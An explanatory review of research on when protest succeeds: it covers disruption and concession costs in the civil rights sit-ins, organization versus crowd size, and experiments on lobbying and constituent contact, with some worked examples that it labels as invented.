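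Newspapers can also describe disruptive protesters differently depending on their cause. Between March 2022 and March 2025, almost a third of the Daily Mail's articles about Just Stop Oil contained at least one insulting word such as "zealots" or "clowns". In the same period, opponents of a London charge on polluting vehicles were cutting down its enforcement cameras with electric saws. The Daily Mail called them "activists" or "vigilantes" and described one as a father of two doing "unpaid voluntary work".

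## When does disruption win concessions without public support?

In May 1960, six stores in Nashville, Tennessee, began serving Black customers at lunch counters that had served only white people. This followed months of sit-ins, in which Black students sat at the counters and stayed. Most white southerners still preferred segregation, so the students hadn't won by persuading them. Disruption usually reduces sympathy for protesters, but a store manager can grant a demand while disliking the people who make it.

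### The two costs

In the 1970s, Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward popularized the idea that disruption wins concessions. The political scientist Joseph Luders turned it into a model of how a target decides whether to concede. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, a chapter of his book on the civil rights movement, Luders (2010) compares the disruption cost, which is what the target loses because of the movement's actions, with the concession cost, which is what it expects to lose by giving in. In his model, the target yields when the disruption cost is larger.

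Suppose a store sells $20,000 of goods a week and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying its suppliers. Students occupy its lunch counter, which drives away white shoppers who would have spent $3,000 a week. Black customers boycott the store, which removes another $4,000. The store loses $7,000 in weekly sales, or $7,000 × 0.30 = $2,100 in earnings.

The manager expects that if he desegregates the counter, white customers who spend $6,000 a week will stay away for ten weeks and then return. At a 30% profit margin, he would lose 10 × $6,000 × 0.30 = $18,000. The protest loses him $2,100 a week, so giving in is cheaper if he expects it to last more than about 8.6 weeks ($18,000 ÷ $2,100).

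A store manager's decision to concede depends on how long he expects the protests to last. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, describe white leaders who at first expected the sit-ins to fizzle out, but by May 1960 one store manager could see no end to them. A Woolworth's manager in Greensboro, North Carolina, where that year's wave of sit-ins began, put the store's loss at about $200,000 and said that profits had fallen by half.

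The cost of conceding also depends on what other stores do. If every store on the street desegregates on the same day, white customers have no segregated store there to switch to. The manager might then lose only $1,000 a week in sales, or $3,000 in earnings over ten weeks, and two weeks of protest would be enough to change his mind. In Austin, Texas, the managers of two national chains refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them. Nashville's six stores desegregated together, on a trial basis, with no advance publicity.

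The size of each cost matters, as well as which is larger. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio describe the four kinds of target that Luders derives from the two costs. The businesses and figures below are invented, and the figures assume a 20-week protest.

| Business | Disruption cost | Concession cost | Kind of target | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown store, if its rivals also desegregate | $42,000 | $3,000 | Accommodator | Gives in |
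| Restaurant next door, whose regulars would leave for good | $40,000 | $45,000 | Vacillator | Makes small concessions, negotiates, calls the police |
| Roadside diner with no Black customers | $1,000 | $30,000 | Resister | Holds out |
| Shoe repair shop | $500 | $500 | Conformer | Follows local custom |

The restaurant owner wavers because he is guessing at both costs, and a slightly different guess would reverse his decision. The shoe repairer has so little at stake that he does whatever his neighbours do.

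Luders uses the model to explain how the civil rights movement won in places where most white people opposed it. These opponents preferred segregation, but few gained much from separate lunch counters, and in most towns they never built a lasting organization to defend them. A poll would have shown that a large majority opposed the students, but not that most of that majority would do little about it. Where white opponents did organize, store managers also had to fear a boycott by white customers. In Albany, Georgia, businesses tried to concede, but the city commission stopped them.

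### Sit-ins in 334 cities

Biggs and Andrews tested whether the sit-ins caused desegregation. They collected data on 334 cities with at least 10,000 residents, including at least 1,000 who were not white, in 14 southern and border states. Students held sit-ins in 66 of these cities between February 1 and April 14, 1960, before any southern city had desegregated its lunch counters. The researchers used lists kept by the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organization, to identify the cities where at least one lunch counter had desegregated by the end of 1961.

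| | Cities | Desegregated by end of 1961 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit-ins in spring 1960 | 66 | 41 | 62% |
| No sit-ins in spring 1960 | 268 | 49 | 18% |

This gap probably exaggerates the effect, because students were more likely to protest in places with fewer committed segregationists. After adjusting for more than 20 city characteristics, Biggs and Andrews estimate that a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A sit-in would therefore raise a 20 percent chance of desegregation (odds of 0.25) to 56 percent (odds of 1.25), but would raise a 2 percent chance to only about 9 percent.

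The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Given the published standard error, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 16. The estimate was 4.3 when the researchers compared cities only with others in the same state, and 6.9 when they used another organization's list of desegregated cities. In the least favourable check, which left out one measure of Black employment, it fell to 2.8 and just missed statistical significance. The study also isn't a natural experiment, so an unmeasured factor, such as a mayor known to be willing to negotiate, could have encouraged both the sit-ins and desegregation.

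The other predictors offer a partial test of Luders's model.

| Difference between cities | Odds of desegregation by end of 1960 |
|---|---|
| 354 members of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, instead of 22 | Almost four times as high |
| Average Black income of $2,100 instead of $1,500 | More than twice as high |
| 98 percent of voters backing strict segregationists instead of 58 percent | Three-quarters lower |
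| A white segregationist organization in the county | Five-sixths lower |

Richer Black customers can inflict a larger disruption cost, and organized segregationists raise the concession cost, so both results fit the model. Luders also expected businesses with national reputations to be more vulnerable, but cities with more workers in large corporations' factories were no more likely to desegregate. The result for average income lost statistical significance in one check. Most importantly, Biggs and Andrews had no figures for what each store lost. Their study is strong evidence that sit-ins worked, but weaker evidence that they worked by changing managers' calculations of costs.

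By May 1963 the Justice Department had counted 204 cities in the region with a desegregated lunch counter, but only 141 with a desegregated restaurant and 109 with a desegregated theatre. This may be because stores with lunch counters already sold goods to Black shoppers and so had more to lose from a boycott, but they were also the protesters' favourite target.

Some cities, such as Orlando, Florida, desegregated with little protest of their own. Managers there may have wanted to avoid a sit-in, or may have seen that nearby stores had desegregated without losing their white customers. Cities became more likely to desegregate after their neighbours had, at least until spring 1961. If the sit-ins started that process, comparing cities with and without sit-ins understates their effect.

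The students won without the support of the white public, but many Black residents supported them by boycotting stores, giving money and filling mass meetings. Without those residents, the stores would have faced only a few dozen students.

### Protest and share prices

Researchers rarely see a company's losses from a protest, but they can use its share price instead. Biggs and Andrews cite a 2007 study by Brayden King and Sarah Soule, who used the New York Times to find 342 protests against publicly traded American companies between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they predicted the company's share price from its usual relationship with the stock market, then measured how far the actual price departed from that prediction between 20 days before the protest and five days after.

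On average, the shares did about 1 percent worse than predicted, or about $10 million for a company worth $1 billion. Without the 68 protests that coincided with other company news, the shortfall was between 0.4 and 1 percent, depending on the averaging method. King and Soule included the days before each protest because investors often hear about a protest in advance. This risks mistaking the effect of a scandal for the effect of the protest, since a scandal could both lower the price and provoke the protest. When they looked only at the day of the protest and the day before, the shortfall was 0.2 to 0.3 percent, and a scandal three weeks earlier can't easily explain this smaller effect.

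Stock prices fell about four points further if the protest concerned workers, and between five and six points further if it concerned consumers. They also fell further when the newspaper's report was longer. Neither the size of the crowd nor a boycott made a clear difference. King and Soule argue that prices fall because investors treat a protest as news that a company has trouble with people it depends on.

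A lower share price is a disruption cost, but Biggs and Andrews point out that this research doesn't show whether the cost is large enough to make companies concede. It also covers only protests that a national newspaper reported. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule 2021), a set of slides, gives some larger losses. Sales fell 4.7 percent after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and the clothing company Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. Soule chose these examples to argue the "yes" side of a debate, so they are probably not typical.

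### Does disruption also move people who resist?

In Luders's model, disruption can win concessions without changing anyone's mind. Shuman and colleagues suggest in a review that disruption can also lead people who resist a cause to support policy change, but they claim only that it "may be effective" at winning concessions from resistant audiences.

The main difficulty is defining "concessions." *Disrupting the System Constructively*, by Shuman, Saguy and colleagues, studied members of advantaged groups who were resistant to social change. It proposed that nonviolent action that breaks the usual rules works better on such people than lawful protest or violence. But the outcome it measured was support for concessions, and survey respondents usually have no power to grant them. If a manager told a researcher on Monday that he opposed desegregation, then desegregated his lunch counter on Tuesday,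 a study of this kind would count the protest as a failure.

Experiments by Feinberg and colleagues also provide evidence against this, since extreme tactics reduced support for the movement largely regardless of people's ideology. Both findings could be right if some people come to like a movement less but favour a settlement to end the trouble. Even so, the evidence that disruption wins over resistant members of the public is weaker than the evidence that it can force a resistant business to make concessions.

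Fishman and Everson argue that protesters can win major concessions through conversation with people in power as well as through disruption. The sit-ins seem to have needed both. Established Black leaders, often from the NAACP or the churches, did most of the negotiating, and in most cities the students who had caused the disruption were not directly involved.

### Companies, councils and legislatures

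King (2011) argues that disruption should be especially important against companies, because a few senior managers make company decisions. A store manager who is losing sales can often end the losses by changing a policy. When protesters block a motorway, the losses fall on drivers and haulage firms rather than on legislators, and no legislator can grant the demand alone.

Legislators who make concessions also risk mainly the loss of votes, so public opinion still matters. If most voters dislike the protesters, giving in to them looks weak, and passing a law against blocking roads may lose fewer votes. Companies can ask a court for help, but they can't change the criminal law.

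This fits the weak evidence that protest directly affects laws. A study cited by Biggs and Andrews found that large, disruptive demonstrations against the Vietnam War drew more attention from Congress but reduced voting for peace. Some research does find an effect. Wayne Santoro, for example, credits Black protest with stronger laws on fair employment and voting rights.

Local authorities fall in between. A mayor doesn't lose sales, but the city pays the police, shopkeepers can complain to her directly, and she can settle many demands with the agreement of a few colleagues. In many southern cities, mayors and council members set up the committees that sought a settlement over the lunch counters.

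A government can also face a high disruption cost when a more powerful government threatens to punish it. Turner and De Fazio examine Northern Ireland in 1968, where civil rights marchers demanded fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections. After television showed police beating marchers in Derry, the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, threatened to cut off money and impose the voting reform himself. But the government in Belfast depended on loyalist voters, who opposed the reform. It banned most marches in Derry and offered housing changes but not the voting reform, as Luders's model predicts for a vacillator.

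One minister, William Craig, didn't fit the model. He faced the same pressures as his colleagues but opposed concessions throughout, and lost his post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology and emotion also affect decisions. They concede that Craig might instead have been seeking power among loyalists, which would fit the model. But if researchers can always find a hidden benefit after the event, the model is consistent with any decision and so can't predict one. A better test is to measure the costs before the outcome is known, as Biggs and Andrews did with rough proxies.

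Disruption can influence a legislature indirectly, through the people it hurts. The historian Young (2024) argues that the movement won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because boycotts in Montgomery, Birmingham and elsewhere forced white business owners to support integration. The pressure was clearly large. By one estimate, there were 758 demonstrations and more than 13,000 arrests in ten weeks of spring 1963. But public concern about civil rights also rose steeply that year, so the boycotts can't fully explain the Act. Disruption explains the deals with local stores better than it explains the Act. According to Biggs and Andrews, the bill's supporters worried that its rules on hotels, restaurants and stores would cost it votes because resistance was so fierce.

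### Where leverage comes from

A movement has leverage over a target when its supporters can withhold or block something the target needs. Workers can withhold their labour, which is why Biggs and Andrews compare the sit-ins to strikes. Customers can withhold their money, but only if they were already spending it there.

Opponents of a new building can try to stop it before it opens, often by objecting to its permits. Biggs and Andrews describe research on Walmart, which was less likely to open a proposed store if protesters had blocked one in a nearby city. It was more likely to go ahead despite protest if the place was isolated and the protest had little chance of spreading. The company seems to have considered the risk of encouraging protest in other towns as well as the difficulty of the immediate fight.

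Protesters can also block a bottleneck, a point that the target's business has to pass through. This takes few people but works only while the target has no way around the blockage. Otherwise the activity may move elsewhere. Biggs and Andrews cite a study which found that violence at American abortion clinics briefly reduced abortions nearby, while abortions in neighbouring areas rose.

In the town with the truck depot, the parents don't work for the owner or buy anything from him, so they can't strike or boycott. They can block his gate, which costs him $5,000 an hour if it is the only one and much less if he can open another at the back. They may do better by going to his customers. If his largest client is a local supermarket where 2,000 families shop, the parents could ask it to insist on cleaner trucks, since refusing the supermarket would cost the owner more than refusing the parents.

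## Do lasting gains depend more on crowd size or on organization?

The parents can use the supermarket to put pressure on the depot owner only if its manager believes that many families would shop elsewhere. A march of 300 people might convince him, and so might an association that can phone 400 members this week to ask them to stay away, then phone them again next month to say that he has agreed. Activists and researchers disagree about whether a movement should spend more of its time drawing crowds or building an organization.

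Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, which summarizes a report on protest in North America and Western Europe, mentions a policymaker who called protest size the most important factor. But in Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), academics named infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the main internal threats to a movement, and a huge crowd can have both problems.

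### Fifty-three challenging groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson tried to measure how much organization helps protest groups succeed. He drew 53 groups at random from the hundreds that had challenged powerful Americans between 1800 and 1945, so his sample was not limited to famous winners. He recorded two kinds of success. A group won acceptance if its opponents recognized it as a legitimate representative, and new advantages if the people it spoke for got benefits they had sought.

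According to *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, 58 percent of the groups won at least one of the two. The winners were more likely to have central leaders and bureaucratic features, such as a written charter and a membership list. They were also less likely to have split, as 43 percent of all the groups did. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, according to a research review by Giugni (1994).

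Gamson published his data, and the most damaging reanalysis came from Jack Goldstone in 1980. He found that groups' organization and tactics had no effect on whether or when they won, and he attributed their success to broad national crises instead. Many of Gamson's 53 groups were trade unions, for example, and a union with perfect membership lists and one with none might both have waited decades for the Depression, when Congress passed a law protecting the right to organize.

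Other reanalyses supported Gamson on some points. Mirowsky and Ross found that bureaucracy and central leadership helped groups win acceptance but not new advantages. A plausible reason is that opponents who want to negotiate need somebody to negotiate with. Frey and colleagues analyzed Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's changes and a version with their own. They found that groups won more new advantages if they avoided splits and didn't try to remove their opponents from power. The evidence for unity is therefore stronger than the evidence for bureaucracy.

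But 53 groups are too few to settle much. If half of them were well organized, the margin of error on the difference in success rates would be about 27 percentage points. Some groups probably also split because they were losing. And Goldstone could be right about crises and organization could still matter, because a group has to survive until a crisis comes to benefit from it.

### Does building an organization waste the moment?

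Piven and Cloward went further than Goldstone and argued that organizing can do harm. Their *Poor People's Movements* (1977) examined American protest during the Depression, the civil rights movement and the campaign for welfare rights. They reasoned that poor people have little money and few friends in office, so their power comes from refusing to do what institutions need from them, such as working, paying rent or obeying the law. Because periods of mass defiance are short, leaders who spend them signing up members take energy away from strikes and sit-ins.

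A membership organization then needs money, and its leaders look for it among richer people and officials. Piven and Cloward argued that these backers pay only as long as the organization helps to calm the unrest. The textbook describes a peace group whose one employee spent most of his time raising money that mostly paid his own salary.

Piven and Cloward argued that governments expand welfare when the poor revolt and cut it when the unrest subsides. Giugni lists studies that tested this on the American riots of the 1960s and got contradictory results. Colby compared states and found that riots led to more welfare recipients and higher payments. Welch found that cities increased spending on controlling and punishing rioters much more than spending to help them. Berkowitz found that neighbourhoods with riots improved no more than others. States and cities pay for different things, so Colby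 and Welch could both be right. Piven and Cloward's argument also rests largely on strikes and sit-ins, so riots are a poor test of it.

The lunch-counter sit-ins partly support Piven and Cloward's argument that poor people win gains through disruption rather than formal organization. Students started the sit-ins without waiting for the established organizations, and the disruption worked. But cities with more NAACP members were also more likely to desegregate, and established local leaders did most of the bargaining, so organization seems to have helped the disruption succeed.

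### Mississippi after the marches

In *Social Movements and Policy Implementation*, Kenneth Andrews compared Mississippi's counties between 1965 and 1971 to study the civil rights movement's influence on the War on Poverty, a set of federal programmes that President Lyndon Johnson launched in 1964. Counties where the movement had a strong "infrastructure", meaning local leaders, resources and organizations, received more money for Community Action Programs, which were supposed to give poor people a say in local services.

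His case studies suggest how organization mattered. Local white leaders set up the first programmes without the activists, hoping to pre-empt them. Where the movement was well organized, activists later joined the decision-making bodies and changed the programmes. This took years of meetings, so it needed people who stayed involved after the protests ended.

Banerjee, Young and Schwartz's *Social Movement Targeting and Policy Outcomes* examines antipoverty funding in 736 Southern counties from 1965 to 1968. Counties with an active movement received almost 50 percent more than counties without one, and funding rose with the level of activity, according to *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty*, a 2020 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin. But Banerjee and colleagues credit the movement's disruption of its business opponents, so the funding increase alone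 doesn't show whether organization or disruption caused it.

Poverty could also explain some of the gap, since the poorest counties had the strongest claim to the money and perhaps the most reason to organize. Andrews dealt with a similar problem in studying elections. According to *Soc 924*, a set of course notes on his book *Freedom Is a Constant Struggle*, earlier mobilization predicted the election of Black officials even after he adjusted for the Black share of the population and Black candidates.

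The same movement had nearly the opposite result in schools. *Local Civil Rights Struggles and School Desegregation* (Andrews, 2004) scored 81 Mississippi counties on seven signs of civil rights activity between 1961 and 1966, such as an NAACP chapter or participation in a mock election for Black residents. It classified a county's movement as sustained if the county had at least five signs and episodic if it had two to four.

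| | Sustained movement (19 counties) | Episodic movement (27) | Little or none (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students in desegregated schools, 1966, average per county | 151 | 72 | 32 |
| Black students who would have to change schools for racial balance, 1972–73 | 45% | 26% | 27% |
| White children in private academies, 1970–71 | 24% | 22% | 12% |

In 1966 Black parents could ask for a place in a white school, but families who asked risked their jobs and their children's safety. More families asked where the movement was strong, though those counties may also have had more Black students. In 1969 the Supreme Court ordered rapid desegregation. White parents founded private academies across the state, and the public schools remained most segregated in the counties with sustained movements. Andrews reports that this pattern held after he accounted for the Black share of the population.

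He explains the contrast by who could take part in the decisions. The poverty programmes had formal ways for residents to contribute, and federal agencies at first backed the activists. Federal staff and local school administrators negotiated desegregation between themselves, so a strong local movement had no way to take part but still alarmed its opponents.

Those opponents were organized too. White segregationists had formed Citizens' Councils in many counties in the 1950s. By the 1970–71 school year, academies enrolled about 23 percent of white children in counties with councils and 8 percent elsewhere. Even after a council had mostly stopped campaigning, it may have left behind people who knew one another and could open a school. This is some of the clearest evidence that organization outlasts protest, although counties with councils were probably already more committed to segregation.

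Andrews's scores don't separate organization from turnout, however. Four of his seven signs record a local chapter or project, and the other three record whether people took part in a statewide campaign. A county could have a sustained movement partly because many residents had turned out, and he didn't count how many did.

### How members become bargaining power

A list of chapters also can't show what an organization does with its members. *Prisms of the People* (2021), by Hahrie Han, Elizabeth McKenna and Michelle Oyakawa, examines how several American grassroots organizations work internally. One is a faith-based group in Cincinnati that campaigned for a tax increase, partly to pay for preschool places. Voters approved the increase in 2016.

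*Prisms of the People* compares an organization to a prism because how much power it produces from people's participation depends on its internal design. In the book's account, the organizations that gained power had members who were strongly committed to one another and would stay through a change of plan. They also had their own base, so no party or donor could easily dictate their demands.

The truck campaign shows why this would matter in a negotiation. Suppose a councillor offers the parents a two-hour morning limit if they drop their demand for a total ban. An association can discuss the offer at a meeting, vote to accept it and call off the protests. If she breaks her word, it can ask its members to vote against her. Nobody can accept an offer on behalf of 300 people who marched on the same Saturday but belong to no organization, so she has less reason to make one.

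Han and her colleagues chose organizations that had already won something. *Movement Emergence and Success* calls this selection on the dependent variable, meaning that researchers choose cases by the outcome they want to explain. Such a study can show how winners used their members, but not how many organizations with the same design lost. Cress and Snow's study of 15 homeless people's organizations has a related problem. All five successful ones had survived for at least a year and stayed active, but that is little evidence that stability helped unless the ten unsuccessful ones were less stable.

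Comparing winners and losers in the same place is more useful. Marshall Ganz compared the United Farm Workers, which organized California's mostly Mexican-American grape pickers in the 1960s, with a better-funded rival union that failed. He credits the United Farm Workers' leadership team, which included both outsiders and people from the farm workers' communities and had to answer regularly to members. For example, the team held a crucial meeting in a Catholic church on Mexican Independence Day, which helped bring workers in.

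Both unions benefited when the government ended a scheme that had let growers replace strikers with temporary workers from Mexico. This may help explain why a union won in the 1960s, as Goldstone would expect, but it can't explain why one did better than the other. Still, two unions are a small sample, and Ganz belonged to the winning one.

### Crowds that gather quickly

Tilly counted numbers among the things movements try to display, but a large crowd also used to show that a movement could organize. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that organizers once had to build an organization to gather a crowd. Before the March on Washington in 1963, they had to hire buses, arrange food and a sound system, and settle arguments between rival groups. By the day of the march, they had people who trusted one another and a way of making decisions. Social media now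 lets a movement gather as many people in days, without the work that used to build that trust and ability to make decisions.

Tufekci thinks such movements often get stuck repeating the tactic that first drew the crowd, because they have no accepted way to choose another. One of her examples is the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, which began over plans to build on the park. When the government agreed to talk, the protesters had no settled way to choose representatives or decide whether to accept an offer. The police later cleared the park.

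If she is right, a crowd of a given size is now a weaker signal to politicians than it was in 1963. A councillor who sees 300 parents marching would want to know whether they had planned it for months or had all responded to an online post that week.

The fall in the success rate of nonviolent campaigns only partly fits Tufekci's argument. The decline began in the mid-2000s, before most movements used social media, so something else probably started it. Her argument also suggests that recent campaigns should be as large as earlier ones but achieve less. Campaigns have in fact shrunk since the 1990s, which could explain part of the decline without any loss of decision-making ability.

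Gethin and Pons suggest that recent movements' lack of stable leaders makes it harder for them to state consistent demands and keep going. They found that even the biggest American protest waves changed few opinions, which is evidence against the idea that size is enough. However, they didn't measure how well organized each wave was, so they can't show that better-organized ones would have done more.

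Serbia's student movement suggests that a movement can do without leaders if it can still make decisions. According to Brechenmacher and Joshi, its leaderless structure has helped it by making it hard for the government to discredit. The students have also changed tactics, from mass rallies to street booths and door-to-door visits in villages that usually support the ruling party. This is evidence against the view that a movement needs formal leaders and written rules, but much less so against Tufekci's argument, which is about the ability to make decisions.

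### Groups that began with a crowd

Some protests lead people to form organizations afterward, as the Tea Party rallies seem to have done. Skocpol and Williamson estimated that the movement had roughly 1,000 local groups. The founders who met at rallies may have been eager to organize anyway, but the rainfall study also found more local organizers where the day had stayed dry, and people's eagerness to organize couldn't have affected the weather.

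The evidence on the Women's March is weaker. Indivisible, a network that grew out of an online guide to pressuring Congress, counted about 6,000 local groups in 2017, but its founders had published the guide in December 2016, a month before the march. Leah Gose and Theda Skocpol (2019) studied similar groups across Pennsylvania and in eight counties in Pennsylvania, Ohio, Wisconsin and North Carolina. They traced the groups to Trump's election and found that friends or social media contacts had started them. The march may have recruited members and encouraged people to continue, but many of these groups would probably have existed without it.

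They also complicate the claim that social media produces crowds without organization, since people who met online went on to hold meetings and support candidates. The No Kings organizers hope to repeat this. Brechenmacher and Joshi report that the organizers spread the rallies across hundreds of places partly to strengthen local civic networks.

### What would separate the two explanations?

Suppose 100 towns have large marches against diesel trucks and 100 have small ones. A lasting parents' association exists in 80 of the towns with large marches and in 20 of those with small ones. Five years later, 40 percent of the towns with an association have a truck rule, compared with 10 percent of the towns without one, whatever the size of their march. A researcher who compared the towns only by march size would find a rule in 34 percent of those with large marches and 16 percent of those with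 small ones.

The meaning of that gap depends on whether the associations or the large crowds came first. If the associations already existed and brought out the crowds, size was a by-product and a bigger march would have changed nothing. If people formed the associations because they had met at a large march, size caused the gap by creating organization. Turnout would be the same in both cases, so researchers also need to know when each group began.

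Existing studies only partly answer this question, because none compared crowds of the same size with and without a lasting organization. The Tea Party study shows that crowds produced organizers, but it can't show how many votes the rallies would have won if nobody had organized afterwards. In Mississippi, much of the organizing came before the poverty money, so organization looks more like a cause than a result, but Andrews couldn't separate its effect from that of turnout. Gamson's study of organization didn't compare crowds, and Gethin and Pons's study of crowds didn't measure organization.

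On this evidence, organization probably matters more than crowd size for gains that take years to win or defend, such as control over how officials spend a budget. The case for organization is weaker when the goal is a quick concession from a store or a council, where a short burst of disruption may be enough. Large crowds can also help build organization, since many of the people who did the later work came out of at least one large set of rallies.

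An experiment could directly test whether organization helps produce lasting gains. After a day of rallies in 1,000 towns, a movement could send paid organizers to 500 of them, chosen at random. If 16 percent of those towns and 10 percent of the rest had adopted a local rule the movement wanted five years later, the six-point gap would exceed its margin of error of about four points. The No Kings organizers, who held about 3,300 rallies on one day in March 2026, have enough towns to run this experiment. They would have to leave half of the towns without paid organizers, which a movement seeking quick results may not accept.

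## How does protest compare with lobbying and contacting legislators?

The parents' association could also ask its members to phone their councillors. Researchers can test this tactic more rigorously than a march, because they can choose at random which legislators hear from constituents and then compare their votes with those of the other legislators. But they have done so only a few times, mostly in American state legislatures and on bills that got little publicity.

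### Emails and phone calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, built an experiment into a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and software sent supporters' emails only to the legislators in one group. Bergan reports in *Contacting your legislator?* that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. Each targeted legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but each represented only about 3,000 people.

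The true effect is probably smaller than 20 points. If each group had 60 legislators and about half supported the bills, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, although adjusting for party would narrow it. An experiment this small can usually detect only large effects. If emails added 8 points, the result would be significant only if chance had inflated the estimate to more than twice that.

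In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar experiment in Michigan with phone calls about a bill requiring schools to adopt an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned 148 state legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator. Bergan and Cole (2014) estimate in *Call Your Legislator* that being targeted made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

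In *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), Bergan reports that legislators who received more calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who received fewer. He suggests that a handful of calls is enough to influence a vote because state legislators hear from so few constituents on most issues. He expects smaller effects on well-publicized issues where the parties have already taken sides.

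An experiment in New Mexico supports the idea that legislators respond to signals of public opinion because they don't know what voters want. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals, then sent district results to a randomly chosen half of the legislature. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote with local opinion. Protest can also influence policy by signalling public opinion, but either signal helps a movement only where the public already agrees with it.

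Calls and emails may become less informative as more groups use them, and a few emails may have little influence in an office that receives thousands. According to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, an organization can now send 10,000 emails for about the price of 100, and legislators and their staff receive so many duplicate messages and form letters that they have had to find new ways to process and interpret them.

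### Lobbyists who bring information

Lobbyists talk to legislators directly, and one theory is that they win support by supplying expertise that legislators lack. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in four experiments in two state legislatures and found no significant effect in any of them.

The most informative experiment was run in a southern state in 2016. A disabled veteran who often lobbied for other veterans met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from 16. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he had briefed them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. After statistical adjustments, the estimated effect was −1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points, so an effect as large as the one in Michigan is very unlikely.

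A legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and his colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than a lobbyist. That is plausible, but much of the gap arose because the staffer happened to be assigned two unusually popular bills. The adjusted gain was four percentage points with a margin of error of about six, so the true effect could be zero. An earlier experiment with the same staffer provides better evidence and found a gain of about five points.

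The other three experiments tested emails from lobbyists for colleges in a northern state, and measured whether legislators tweeted support for the colleges' funding requests. Hardly any did, and in the last experiment none of the 196 legislators tweeted, whether or not they had received an email. In two of the three, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent only some of them a page of research, so these tested the effect of the research page rather than lobbying as a whole.

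None of the experiments tested the effects of long relationships between lobbyists and legislators or of help with drafting bills. Camp and his colleagues note that their lobbyists stepped in late, when the text of the bills was mostly final. The results are good evidence that a single briefing rarely wins over a legislator, but they don't show that professional lobbying fails.

### What donors get

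A briefing can work only if a legislator's office agrees to a meeting. In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal organization, asked 191 House members to meet with groups of about a dozen of its local members who wanted to ban a chemical, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described the attendees as "local campaign donors", and its emails to the other 127 described them as "local constituents".

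| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Deputy chief of staff, legislative director or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) conclude that senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often to donors. The counts were small, with eight meetings from 64 offices (12.5 percent) for donors and three from 127 (2.4 percent) for non-donors. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, and the emails requesting the meetings differed by only a few words.

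The donors' better access didn't visibly change policy. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman say nine cosponsors are too few to show much about the effect of access on legislation. Their result suggests that a movement whose members can't afford to donate will find it harder to make its case in person, which is one reason such movements turn to protest.

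### How often policy changes anyway

Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed lobbying efforts in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* and found that most did not change policy. *Writing your representatives* reports that neither lobbying budgets nor campaign contributions predicted which side would win. The researchers were sceptical of this result and suggested that spending by opposing sides may cancel out.

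Most movements fail, so one failure is weak evidence against a movement's tactics. Successes can mislead too. Suppose that 10 percent of towns would pass a given rule within a year, with or without a march. If ten towns hold marches, there is about a one in four chance that two or more will pass the rule even if marching has no effect, and marching would then seem to have at least doubled the success rate.

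The base rate also depends on how far a proposal has already advanced. In the southern experiment, nine of the 16 veterans' bills the advocate lobbied for became law, although his briefings won no measurable extra support. To judge a campaign's record, a reader needs to know how often similar proposals pass without one.

### Why these effects don't fit on one scale

The studies of phone calls, lobbying and marches measured very different things, so it is hard to rank the three by how much change each produces per dollar.

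| Tactic | What researchers measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, New Hampshire | Legislators' votes on a bill | +20 points |
| Phone calls, Michigan | Legislators' votes on a bill | +12 points |
| Advocate's briefings, southern state | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points |
| Mentioning donations, US House | Meetings with senior officials | 5.5% to 18.8% |
| Tea Party rallies | Republican share of the vote | +1.55 points |
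| Sit-ins | Desegregation of a lunch counter | Odds about five times as high |

A 12-point gain among legislators can't be compared directly with a 1.55-point gain among voters, because changing a legislator's vote affects one bill, while electing a different legislator affects every vote for years. A phone campaign also needs an existing bill to support, whereas a march might lead a legislator to propose one.

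The effect of the same calls also depends on whether councillors are still undecided. In the invented town, the parents need two of the four undecided councillors. If each has a 30 percent chance of voting yes and decides independently, the rule passes 35 percent of the time. If calls raise each councillor's chance by 12 percentage points, to 42 percent, the rule passes 56 percent of the time. But if all four had firmly decided to vote no, the calls would have no effect.

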